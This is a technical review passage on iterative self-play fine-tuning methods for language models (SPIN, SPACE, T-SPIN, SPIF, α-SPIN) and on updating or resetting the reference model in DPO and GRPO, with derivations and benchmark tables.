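In the original experiments, the gains shrank from round to round but never turned negative. This may be partly because the learning rate was lower and β higher near the end. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with SPIN, which they ran for five rounds on Mistral-7B without prior SFT, again with 50,000 UltraChat examples. They averaged ten tests, including harder ones such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so their averages are not comparable with those above.

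| Round | SPIN, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, average | SPACE, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 48.42 | 37.68 | 48.42 | 37.68 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 38.29 | 50.18 | 41.32 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 32.85 | 51.48 | 45.41 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 40.26 | 51.83 | 45.55 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 34.87 | 52.03 | 45.84 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 34.70 | 52.43 | 46.02 |

SPIN's score peaked in the third round and finished barely above where it started. Three-quarters of the drop after the peak came from GSM8K, where the score changed by more than five points between rounds. GSM8K has about 1,300 problems, so changes of that size are unlikely to be only noise. Self-play versions of IPO and SimPO, which also train on the gap between two answers, gained little or nothing overall.

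SPIN's scores do not always fall over successive rounds. Li and colleagues ran SPIN for three rounds with five random seeds on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B. The average score over four tests rose every round on the two smaller models, and on the largest it fell by only 0.1 points in the third round. However, the decline in the *SPACE* experiment appeared only after the third round, so three rounds may be too few to show one.

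### Does the loss go flat?

Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to the loss. As the model improves, its answers come to resemble the human ones. If y′ is the same text as y, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, for every policy. They argue that every policy is then optimal, so training can lead to any of them.

This is correct for an identical pair, which gives no gradient. But such a pair has no effect on the policy, which moves only in response to the other pairs. Identical pairs must also be very rare, because two answers of a few hundred tokens sampled from the same distribution almost never match word for word.

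When the distributions match but the sampled answers differ, the outcome depends on the type of loss. The table gives the loss averaged over the two equally common orders of a pair, for different values of β times the gap.

| β × gap | Linear loss | Logistic loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (policy unchanged) | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.13 |

Once the distributions of human and generated answers match, a linear loss is flat, because the policy's gain on a pair of answers in one order cancels its loss on the same pair in the other order. The logistic loss, which SPIN uses, is lowest when the policy stays where it is, as Chen and colleagues had already proved in their fixed-point argument. *SPACE*'s diagnosis may partly reflect a slip in notation. It prints SPIN's objective as the difference between two separate losses, ℓ(human answer's reward) − ℓ(generated answer's reward). That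 expression averages to zero for every policy once the distributions match, whatever ℓ is, but SPIN applies ℓ to the difference between the rewards.

With finite data, a match between the model's distribution and the human one is less stable than the theory suggests. Each prompt has one human answer and one generated answer, so even if the distributions were equal, the training set would contain 50,000 pairs with an arbitrary winner. A model can reduce its training loss by memorising these winners. DPO has the same problem of one-sided labels when each pair has a single human judgement. The problem gets worse as the real differences between the two sets of answers disappear.

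### Evidence that SPIN overshoots

The training measurements suggest that SPIN separates the two kinds of answers too strongly. Li and colleagues found that the size of the gradient started near 10⁴ during SPIN training and quickly collapsed to around 10⁻⁴. The pairs are fixed within a round, so a rapid collapse cannot come from the answers becoming more alike. The logistic loss produces such a collapse once the gap is very large. If the σ factor alone accounted for the drop, β times the gap would have to reach about 19, which means a gap of about 190 nats with β = 0.1.

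Wang and colleagues also report that under SPIN the margin between human and generated answers grew during the first round, while the implicit reward of the human answers fell. In ordinary DPO, such a fall can accompany an improvement, but in SPIN it is a worse sign. The average log-ratio of the human answers equals

KL(p_data || π_t) − KL(p_data || π),

the amount by which the new policy has moved closer to the data in forward KL. If the average is negative, the policy has moved further from the distribution it is supposed to match.

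A small β would have this effect. In the two-answer example, an exact round with β = 1 raises the human answers' average log-ratio by 0.02, while one with β = 0.1 lowers it by 0.95. The up-and-down GSM8K scores would also be consistent with a small β, since a policy that overshoots its target crosses it in alternate directions. This explanation is only an inference from SPIN's formula, and likelihood displacement between similar answers could also lower the human answers' reward. Running SPIN at β = 1 with everything else unchanged would test the explanation directly.

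### SPACE: separate scores for real and generated answers

SPACE replaces the comparison within each pair with a classification of each answer. Let L(y) = log [π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)]. With equal numbers of human and generated answers, the loss is

−log σ(L(y)) − log σ(−L(y′)).

The first term is small when the policy makes the human answer more likely than π_t did, and the second is small when it makes the generated answer less likely. Suppose the human answer's log-ratio is 3 and the generated answer's is −7. If both log-ratios fall by 7, to −4 and −14, the gap is still 10, so SPIN's loss at β = 0.1 stays at 0.31, while SPACE's loss rises from 0.05 to 4.02. Under SPIN, the policy can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the generated answer's log-ratio falls faster, but it can no longer do this under SPACE.

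The method comes from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by learning to distinguish its samples from noise with a known distribution. Here the previous model supplies the noise. If there are μ generated answers for each human one, an answer y is human with probability

p_data(y)/[p_data(y) + μπ_t(y)].

A classifier based on L(y) gives exactly this probability when L(y) = log [p_data(y)/π_t(y)], and the policy then equals p_data. The general loss multiplies the second term by μ and shifts both σ functions to allow for the unequal numbers.

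In SPACE, a pair of identical answers now affects training. Its loss rises from 1.39 at L = 0 to 1.63 at L = 1 or −1, so the pair holds the answer's probability at its previous level. In that respect SPACE repairs the weakness that Wang and colleagues describe. When the distributions match, leaving the policy unchanged minimises the loss, as it already does in SPIN.

SPACE also has no β in its log-ratios, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. SPIN would have the same exact one-round optimum at that setting. If SPIN ran at its usual β of 0.1, the two methods differ both in how the loss treats each answer and in how far an exact round would move the model. Either difference could explain why the human answers' reward rose under SPACE.

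SPACE's improvement is large for this literature. It raised Mistral-7B's average by four points, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 23.63% to 35.90%. With 50,000 human answers, it also beat SFT on 200,000. Generating more answers helped mainly at the start. Using three per prompt instead of one raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both averages were 51.83. On eight H100 processors, a round took about 4 hours with one answer per prompt, 11 hours with three and 18 hours with seven.

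### T-SPIN: a third answer from the initial model

A partly overlapping team tried another repair. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, repeat the diagnosis of a vanishing gap and add an answer y₀ from the initial model, π₀, to each pair. The loss of their method, T-SPIN, is

ℓ(a log π(y | x) − a log π(y′ | x)) + w ℓ(a log π(y′ | x) − a log π(y₀ | x)).

The constant a (α in the paper) scales the log-probabilities, and w (β in the paper) sets the weight of the second comparison. The policy should rank the human answer above the current model's answer, and the current model's answer above the initial model's. The second term depends on the policy even if y and y′ are identical.

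T-SPIN also drops the reference model. In the underlying game, it replaces the opponent's penalty for KL divergence from π_t with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The opponent's best policy is then proportional to exp(f/a), so the scoring function f is a·log π. The aim is to make training agree with generation, because SPIN's reward is a ratio and an answer can have a high reward while remaining unlikely. In the paper's measurements, human answers under SPIN had higher rewards than generated ones but eventually had lower log-likelihoods. Under T-SPIN, their log-likelihoods stayed higher than those of the generated answers.

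Without the reference, p_data is no longer a fixed point, which the paper's argument about vanishing gaps does not address. Once the distributions match, Jensen's inequality still favours equal scores for y and y′, but without a reference, equal scores make all answers equally probable instead of leaving their probabilities unchanged. Suppose the dataset and the current model both give A 60% of the time, the initial model gave it 50%, and a and w are both 1. The loss is lowest when the log-odds of A are log(0.54/0.44), a probability of 55%, so a round that minimised the loss exactly would move the model away from data it had already matched.

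The second comparison also does the opposite of a penalty that pulls the policy towards the base model. It ranks the initial model's answers as the worst of the three and rewards the policy for moving away from them. This makes sense if every round has improved the model, but the loss ranks the newer answer above the older one even when a round has made the model worse.

Even so, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that T-SPIN improves more steadily than SPIN on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, with the clearest gains in mathematics and instruction-following. T-SPIN trained on a quarter of the annotated examples performed about as well as SFT on the full set, and better on some tasks. T-SPIN may be useful in practice without converging to the data distribution, especially if training stops after a few rounds, but its success would then be weak evidence for the theory that motivated it.

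### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues place SPIN in an older family of methods, adversarial imitation learning, which researchers developed for tasks such as robot control. One player learns a reward that is high for an expert's behaviour and low for the learner's. The other adjusts the learner's policy to earn more of that reward. When no reward scores the two differently, the learner has matched the expert. In SPIN, the expert is the dataset and the learned reward is the implicit reward β log(π/π_t).

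Different limits on the reward produce different measures of distance between the policy and the expert. Li and colleagues show that SPIN with a linear loss minimises total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With a logistic loss and β of at least 1, repeated exact rounds reduce KL(p_data || π_t). Both derivations require a cap, R, on the size of the reward, which SPIN doesn't enforce. Their bound on how far the averaged players are from equilibrium after K rounds grows with R²/√K, so it is uninformative if R can be arbitrarily large.

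Their remedy subtracts a penalty on the squared reward, with weight c, averaged equally over human and generated answers. The best reward for an answer y is then

r(y) = (1/c) × [p_data(y) − π_t(y)]/[p_data(y) + π_t(y)].

The two players now minimise a version of the chi-squared divergence, which compares the dataset with an even mixture of the dataset and the model. The reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c, so one extremely unusual answer can no longer dominate the signal. If the dataset makes an answer a million times more likely than the model does, SPIN's ideal scoring function gives it log(1,000,000), or 13.8, while the bounded reward is just under 1/c.

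Substituting the implicit reward gives the loss of their method, self-play imitation fine-tuning (SPIF):

½(β L(y) − 1/c)² + ½(β L(y′) + 1/c)²,

plus a term proportional to L² that discourages large changes from the previous round. Like IPO, it aims for a finite target and pushes back if the policy goes past it. Unlike IPO, it has a separate target for each answer, so it also shares SPACE's main advantage. For an identical pair, or for matching distributions, the loss is lowest when the policy doesn't change.

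A bounded reward doesn't by itself keep the step small. The experiments use c = 2 and β = 0.001, so a reward of 0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of 500 nats, far more than training should produce. The extra term could be what limits the step. In the practical loss as Li and colleagues state it, with their listed weight of 0.001, this term moves the best log-ratio to about 1 nat. However, their derivation multiplies the term by β², which would make it negligible. Without the term, Qwen3-4B scored 1.9 points lower on HellaSwag and less than half a point lower on each of the other three tests.

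SPIF still trained more stably than SPIN. Its gradient stayed roughly between 10 and 100, and its rewards, though much smaller than SPIN's, separated human answers from generated ones. The table averages the scores that Li and colleagues report on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande, using the third round for the self-play results.

| Model | Start | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
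| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF came first on all three models, and also on GSM8K for the two smaller ones. But its lead over SPACE was at most one point, and Li and colleagues examined the choice of c on the same four tests they used to compare the methods. SPIN performed about the same as plain SFT, a much weaker result than in 2024. SPACE's gain over the starting Mistral model was also smaller here, at less than two points, although the tests and model version differed.

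For Qwen3 models the dataset is probably part of the problem. Qwen3-4B already solved 85% of GSM8K before any self-play, so on many prompts its own answer may be as good as UltraChat's or better. Li and colleagues give such pairs as a reason to restrain the reward, since the UltraChat answer is then wrongly labelled as better. A bounded reward limits the damage from each wrong label but cannot correct it. When they extended SPIF to six rounds on Qwen3-4B, the average score levelled off after the third.

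## Adding a penalty towards the base model and mixing past opponents

SPIN measures its KL penalty from the previous round's model, so its loss does not limit the total distance from the base model. Alami and colleagues tried to address this by adding a penalty towards the base model and by taking the rejected answers from several earlier models instead of only the latest. Other researchers have moved the reference away from the base model, because a penalty towards a fixed base model can hold back useful learning.

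### How small steps add up

Suppose the reward stays the same in every round, and each round reaches the exact optimum for a penalty weight of β. By the closed form, the first round multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(r(y)/β) and then normalises. The next round takes the result as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again. After T rounds,

π_T(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(T r(y)/β).

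This is also the optimum of a single round with a penalty of β/T towards the base model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence. The table shows the earlier three-answer example, in which C looks impressive but is wrong, over four rounds at β = 1.

| Round | Probability of C | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from previous round | KL from base model |
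| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.46 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.73 | −0.48 | 0.13 | 2.52 |

No round moves the policy by more than 0.18 nats, and the last step is the smallest. Yet the policy ends with a true reward of −0.48, exactly what one round at β = 0.25 would have given. The penalty never pulls the policy back towards the base model, because in each round it depends on the distance from a model that already contains the errors of earlier rounds.

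### α-SPIN: splitting the penalty

Alami and colleagues call their method α-SPIN. It replaces the KL term behind SPIN's loss with

α KL(π || π_prev) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_base),

where π_prev is the previous round's model and α is between 0 and 1. Written out, this sum is

Σ π(y) [log π(y) − α log π_prev(y) − (1 − α) log π_base(y)].

The geometric mixture of π_prev and π_base is π_mix(y) = π_prev(y)^α π_base(y)^(1−α) / N, where N makes the probabilities sum to one. The sum of the two penalties equals KL(π || π_mix) − log N. Since N does not depend on π, the two penalties have the same effect as a single penalty towards the mixture. Nash-MD, a self-play method that relies on a judge, uses the same mixture.

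N cancels in DPO's loss, as Z does, so the training code only has to replace the reference's log-probability for each answer with a weighted average of the previous model's log-probability (weight α) and the base model's (weight 1 − α). If the previous model gives an answer a log-probability of −110 and the base model gives it −120, the reference value is −110.5 at α = 0.95 and −112 at α = 0.8. Neither model changes during a round, so developers can compute these values in advance. Setting α to 1 recovers SPIN, and setting it to 0 makes the base model the reference in every round.

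With a fixed reward, this penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the base model. If we count each multiplication by exp(r/β) as one step, raising π_prev to the power α scales the accumulated steps by α before the new round adds another. The total after round t is therefore s_t = 1 + α s_{t−1}. After T rounds it is (1 − α^T)/(1 − α), which never exceeds 1/(1 − α), so the policy approaches the optimum for a single penalty of β(1 − α) towards the base model. Once successive models are nearly identical, the penalty towards the previous model has almost no effect, and only the part towards the base model still matters.

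The next table applies this to the three-answer example at β = 1.

| α | Steps after three rounds | Steps in the limit | True reward after three rounds | True reward in the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (SPIN's reference) | 3 | Unlimited | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 2.85 | 20 | 0.04 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 5 | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

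Alami and colleagues report results only for α = 0.95, which in this idealised case barely differs from SPIN over three rounds. Drift would take 14 rounds to get halfway to its limit, and that limit is equivalent to a penalty of only β/20. A bound on drift therefore doesn't guarantee quality. Developers need to choose α and β together. With β = 5 and α = 0.8, for example, the limit equals the drift from one round at β = 1, but the model approaches it in smaller steps.

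### SPIN's reward changes every round

The fixed-reward calculation suits self-play against an unchanging reward model better than SPIN. An exact round of SPIN multiplies π_prev by [p_data/π_prev]^(1/β), so its implied reward is log [p_data(y)/π_prev(y)]. This reward shrinks to zero as the model approaches the data distribution and changes sign if the model overshoots, so in theory SPIN's drift has an endpoint even without a penalty towards the base model.

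With the mixture as reference, an exact round gives

π(y) ∝ π_mix(y) [p_data(y)/π_prev(y)]^(1/β).

Setting π equal to π_prev gives a fixed point proportional to p_data^(1−w) π_base^w, with w = β(1 − α)/[1 + β(1 − α)]. The base penalty therefore keeps the model from fully matching the dataset's distribution. At α = 0.95 and SPIN's usual β of 0.1, w is only 0.5%, but at α = 0.5 and β = 1, w is a third. In the earlier two-answer example, where the dataset gives A 60% of the time and the base model 50%, a model trained with those last settings would settle at giving A 56.7% of the time.

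Stopping short wastes information if the dataset's answers are better than the model's, but it limits the damage if they are worse.

The base penalty doesn't prevent overshooting either. Each exact round multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds by α − 1/β. At β = 0.1, lowering α from 1 to 0.95 changes this factor from −9 to −9.05.

A penalty towards the base model could still reduce errors that a round of training introduces by accident, for instance when the model memorises which of two equally good answers came from the dataset. If nothing else corrected such an error, the penalty would multiply it by α each round, so at α = 0.95, 86% of it would remain after three rounds.

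### Mixing past opponents

In SPIN's algorithm, the opponent is always the latest model. But the code Chen and colleagues published also reuses the previous round's pairs, so from the second round on, half of the rejected answers come from the model before the latest one, although the reference in the loss is still the latest model alone. Alami and colleagues point out this discrepancy and generalise both versions with a history length h, the number of recent models that supply rejected answers in equal shares. The published algorithm has h = 1 and the code has h = 2. With unlimited h, the opponent is an average over all past models, as in fictitious play.

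To see what this does, let q be the average distribution of the opponents. An exact round then gives

π(y) ∝ π_prev(y) [p_data(y)/q(y)]^(1/β).

The table shows the probability of A in the two-answer example at β = 0.5, where ordinary SPIN cycles indefinitely. In the dataset, the probability of A is 60%.

| Opponent | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
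| Latest model | 50% | 69.2% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Latest two models | 50% | 69.2% | 69.9% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| All models so far, including the base model | 50% | 69.2% | 69.9% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

With two opponents, the model still cycles, but half as fast. In the second round, the average of the opponents' 50% and 69.2% is close to the dataset's 60%, leaving almost nothing to correct. Averaging over all past models makes later changes smaller, because each new model makes up a smaller share of the opponent mixture. At β = 0.1, a second opponent also shrinks the swing, so the second round takes A from 98% to 8% instead of almost to zero.

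Averaging therefore regularises training by preventing any single model from determining the next round's training signal. Alami and colleagues connect this to a game-theory result that a smoothed form of fictitious play is a case of "follow the regularised leader", a method in which a player chooses the strategy with the best record over all past rounds, after subtracting a penalty. The drawback of averaging is a slower response. In the second round of the example, the latest model is nine points too high, and mixing in past opponents does not lower it.

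Mixing past opponents could reduce SPIN's instability, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its gap-based loss, by making the opponent change more slowly. However, it doesn't limit how far the model moves from the base model, because past models only supply the answers to beat and the penalty still measures distance from the latest one.

### Tests on a 2-billion-parameter model

Alami and colleagues tested α-SPIN on Gemma-2B, using prompts and chosen answers from UltraChat200k. For every value of h, the first round used 50,000 pairs and later rounds used 100,000. They trained for four epochs per round with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA restricts how the model can change, so every run had some regularisation beyond the KL penalty.

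This table gives results on the Open LLM Leaderboard for α = 0.95.

| Round | Average, h = 1 | Average, h = 2 | GSM8K, h = 1 | GSM8K, h = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46.63 | 46.65 | 18.20 | 19.33 |
| 2 | 46.57 | 47.19 | 17.66 | 20.39 |
| 3 | 46.69 | 47.60 | 18.12 | 21.23 |

The average score rose by almost a point over the three rounds with two opponents but hardly changed with one. The six third-round scores with one opponent average 46.64, not the printed 46.69. GSM8K accounts for more than half of the final gap between the two settings. MMLU was slightly lower with two opponents.

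Each setting was run only once and the scores have no error bars, but the first round gives a rough idea of the noise. The only opponent available in that round is the base model, so h = 1 and h = 2 are the same procedure, yet their scores differ by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on Winogrande. The third-round gaps of 3.1 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on HellaSwag are larger than these differences, and the h = 2 average rose in both later rounds. This is moderate evidence that mixing opponents helped on this model.

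The evidence for the base penalty is much weaker. The leaderboard results do not include ordinary SPIN, so they can't show what the penalty contributed. Alami and colleagues compare α-SPIN with SPIN, both with h = 2, only on MT-Bench charts. α-SPIN appears better in the humanities and science, and its third round shows the largest gains in reasoning and role-play. The two methods are similar in mathematics, coding and extraction. Since MT-Bench is poor at separating even models from different laboratories, these differences from single runs could easily be noise.

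With α below 0.8, the models stayed too close to the base model, and their scores did not rise significantly from round to round. The fixed-reward calculation doesn't predict this, since at α = 0.8 three rounds still cover 2.44 steps out of a possible 3. The real training signal may have weakened faster than the calculation assumes. Gains of half a point per round may also have been too small to detect reliably at any α.

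Fictitious play slightly improved α-SPIN's results in writing, humanities and science on MT-Bench, but slightly worsened its reasoning. It appeared to help ordinary SPIN more. Three rounds are too few to test it properly, because Alami and colleagues leave the base model out of the average after the first round. In the third round, fictitious play therefore uses the same two opponents as h = 2. A third opponent is added only in the fourth round.

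TPAW, a later method from *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses past models as both opponents and references. It collects rejected answers from the three latest models and computes SPIN's loss once with each of them as the reference. For each pair of answers, it gives the most weight to the reference against which the policy separates the two least well. It also increases the weight of a dataset answer that has become less likely under the policy than under that reference, which counteracts likelihood displacement.

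Li, Zhou and colleagues report that TPAW beats SPIN across several models and benchmarks, and they describe using past models as implicit regularisation. But the window of past models moves forward, so the base model drops out in the fourth round and total drift again has no fixed limit. It is also hard to separate the benefit of using past models from that of the two weighting schemes. SPIN was fairly stable in their experiments. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its average on the original leaderboard rose from 56.28 to 57.13 in the first round and reached 57.61 in the fourth.

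### Why the geometric mixture is hard to sample from

DPO's derivation assumes that the compared answers come from the reference model. α-SPIN breaks this assumption, because its rejected answers come from past models while its reference is a geometric mixture. A consistent version would sample the rejected answers from the mixture.

The mixture's relative probability is easy to compute for a finished answer, but sampling from the mixture is hard. Combining the two models' next-token probabilities at each position gives the wrong distribution over complete answers. Suppose every answer has two tokens, the first being A or B, and both models assign A a probability of 50%. After A, the two models give the same probabilities for the next token. After B, one model gives C 90% and D 10%, while the other gives C 10% and D 90%.

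With α = 0.5, combining the models token by token gives B half the time. In the correct mixture, each answer's weight is the square root of the product of its two probabilities. Answers that begin with A have a total weight of 0.5, and those that begin with B have 0.5 × (√0.09 + √0.09) = 0.3. The correct probability of B is therefore 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.

The sampler must make B less likely before reaching the point where the models disagree. In general, choosing each token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation. The error in this example is much smaller at α = 0.95, since the correct probability of B is 48%, but such errors can accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

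Alami and colleagues tried to train a sampler using a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each sequence with probability proportional to a given score. They used the unnormalised mixture, π_prev^α π_base^(1−α), as the score. In each round they fine-tuned the previous model for ten epochs on 1,000 prompts from either web text or UltraChat. Benchmark performance fell from the second round on.

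They attribute the failure to the details of GFlowNet training, which would need more work to produce an accurate sampler. That seems plausible, as the sampler had to generalise from 1,000 prompts to a much larger set. But they did not measure how closely the sampler matched the mixture, so the experiment can't show whether correct samples would have helped.

A developer may be able to test this with less compute by generating several answers from the previous model and choosing among them with weights proportional to (π_base/π_prev)^(1−α). At α = 0.95, an answer whose log-probability is 40 nats higher under the previous model than under the base model would receive a weight of e⁻², or about 0.14, so a moderate number of samples might be enough.

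An arithmetic mixture avoids the problem, because one can pick a model at random and let it write the whole answer. However, a penalty towards this mixture no longer splits into separate penalties towards the two models.

### Updating the reference during DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed reference can cause over-optimisation in DPO. As the gap between chosen and rejected answers grows, the loss flattens. If the chosen answers are already losing probability by then, the gradient is too small to do much to reverse the decline. Moving the reference resets the gap to zero and makes the loss steep again.

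Their trust-region methods update the reference within a single training run on fixed preference pairs. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps (this τ is unrelated to IPO's). A soft update replaces the reference's parameters after every step with a weighted average of its own and the policy's.

The soft updates replace the original reference quickly. With 80% of the weight on the policy, less than 1% of the original reference remains after three steps. The penalty then limits only how far the policy moves over the last few steps, and the learning rate and length of training mostly determine how far it moves in total.

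Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one from the pretrained model, which they fine-tuned on UltraChat, and one from Meta's own chat model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with 80% soft updates and with hard updates every 32 steps. KTO is a loss that scores answers individually instead of in pairs.

| Model and loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
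| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained start, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Pretrained start, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Pretrained start, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
| Chat model, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Chat model, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Chat model, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

DPO and IPO's gains when starting from the pretrained model are far larger than the reported standard deviation of 0.8 points. On the chat model, part of the gain may come from longer responses, because DPO's raw win rate rose by about nine points with either update but its length-controlled win rate rose by only about three. On Arena-Hard, the chat model's DPO score rose from 32.6% to 34.7% with soft updates and fell to 32.4% with hard ones. The confidence intervals for these scores extend between 1.6 and 3.0 points to either side. The fixed-reference scores come from an earlier paper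 whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated.

IPO sets a finite target for the gap between two answers, which is supposed to prevent over-optimisation. Each hard update of the reference model restarts the gap from zero, so a target of 5 allows a total gap of about 50 after ten updates. With a moving reference, IPO therefore no longer limits how far apart training can push two answers. Its large gain suggests that the fixed target was too restrictive in this set-up.

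The results on older Pythia models were less consistent. In direct comparisons on 500 prompts per task, DPO with hard updates beat ordinary DPO in five of six combinations of model size and task, while DPO with soft updates won only three. The 6.9-billion-parameter model with soft updates lost to ordinary DPO on both tasks, by 47.8% to 40.0% on summarisation.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared quality at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. On 150 provocative prompts, GPT-4 rated methods with fixed and moving references about equally at low KL. At higher KL, the fixed-reference methods began to decline while the moving-reference methods kept improving, so lowering β did not have the same effect as moving the reference. They repeated the earlier small experiment with three-step sequences over 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO shifted probability onto sequences outside the data, while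 DPO with a moving reference reduced it.

### Resetting the reference in reinforcement learning

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets more directly, because they had a gold reward model. Like Gao and colleagues, they trained a proxy on the gold model's labels. They then used a variant of GRPO to train policies to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often the gold model scored each policy's summary above the dataset's.

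| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Resets helped GRPO greatly in three of the four cases. They changed DPO's results by less than two points, far less than the gains Gorbatovski and colleagues found with Llama.

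The GRPO result is surprising because a run with resets should have the same optimum as one with a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tried many fixed values of β on Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets. They also kept the base model as the reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in the i-th stage, which should have the same optimum as resetting at every stage. This schedule beat a constant β but did worse than resets. The equivalence holds for exact optimisation, but the outcome of a real run evidently also depends on the path it takes.

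They attribute this to continuing each stage well after the reward levels off. During that time, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. The proxy's error on the policy's current answers also falls, so the next stage starts where the proxy is more reliable. A stronger penalty helps keep the policy in that region. On Pythia 1B, they searched β values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.08 without.

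Two features of the set-up complicate this explanation. Resets required many more gradient steps, and the code applied its training library's standard KL estimate inside the loss. If this is the low-noise estimate common in GRPO, its gradient is that of the forward KL, and resets would not be equivalent to a smaller β even with exact optimisation.

Resets also lost their advantage on AlpacaFarm, a broader set of general instructions, where Ackermann and colleagues stopped the runs early and used GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had win rates of 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference, and 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty, gave the best result at all three sizes.

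In long training runs for reasoning, developers have reset the reference model mainly to keep the policy learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the accumulated KL from a fixed reference can dominate the objective and stall training after a few hundred steps. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run caused performance on programming problems to drop sharply. In other cases, progress stopped while the KL divergence suddenly rose. Replacing the reference with a recent policy and clearing the optimiser's stored state restored stability. Because both changes were made together, the recovery can't be credited to the new reference alone.

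Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that a fixed reference can fail even when the reward is exactly right. They measure coverage by the average number of samples a model needs to produce a best answer. The base model in their example needs at most six, but training it with REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, can make best answers extremely rare before the model eventually recovers. The average reward rises throughout.

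This happens because an answer's score in the model changes in proportion to its current probability. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain on a rarer but better one. Once the best answer is very rare, the model gets almost no signal to restore it. Before the model comes within ε of the best possible reward, the number of samples needed to find a best answer can temporarily grow like exp(1/√ε), ignoring constants, which is about 22,000 for ε = 0.01.

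A penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak, of order ε, for the policy to get within ε of the best reward, but a penalty that weak starts to restrain the policy only after coverage has collapsed. Resetting the reference avoids this trade-off, because a strong penalty can protect coverage within each stage while the policy still reaches the optimum over successive stages. For a simplified class of policies built on fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that, with these resets, the total number of samples and training steps depends on the base model's coverage.

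The proof relies on the same accumulation that ruins the policy in the three-answer example, but Huang and colleagues treat the reward as the true objective. Replacing the learned rewards in that example with the true ones raises the true reward after four rounds at β = 1 from −0.48 to 0.97.

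## Self-play scored by a judge

SPIN and α-SPIN assume that the dataset's answer wins every comparison. When a judge picks the winner instead, a policy's score depends on its opponent, so training becomes a game between policies. The main methods differ in which opponent the policy faces and which model the KL penalty keeps it close to.

### Preferences that form a circle

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. If a dataset compares the three pairs equally often, every answer wins as many comparisons as it loses. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three the same reward, and RLHF with a KL penalty leaves the policy identical to the reference model, whatever the value of β.

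The fitted rewards also depend on how often each pair appears in the dataset. If the compared answers come from a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C's fitted reward is about 0.2 above A's and 0.8 above B's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a preference model, which estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a random person prefers answer y to answer y′. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this estimate does not depend on how often each pair appears.

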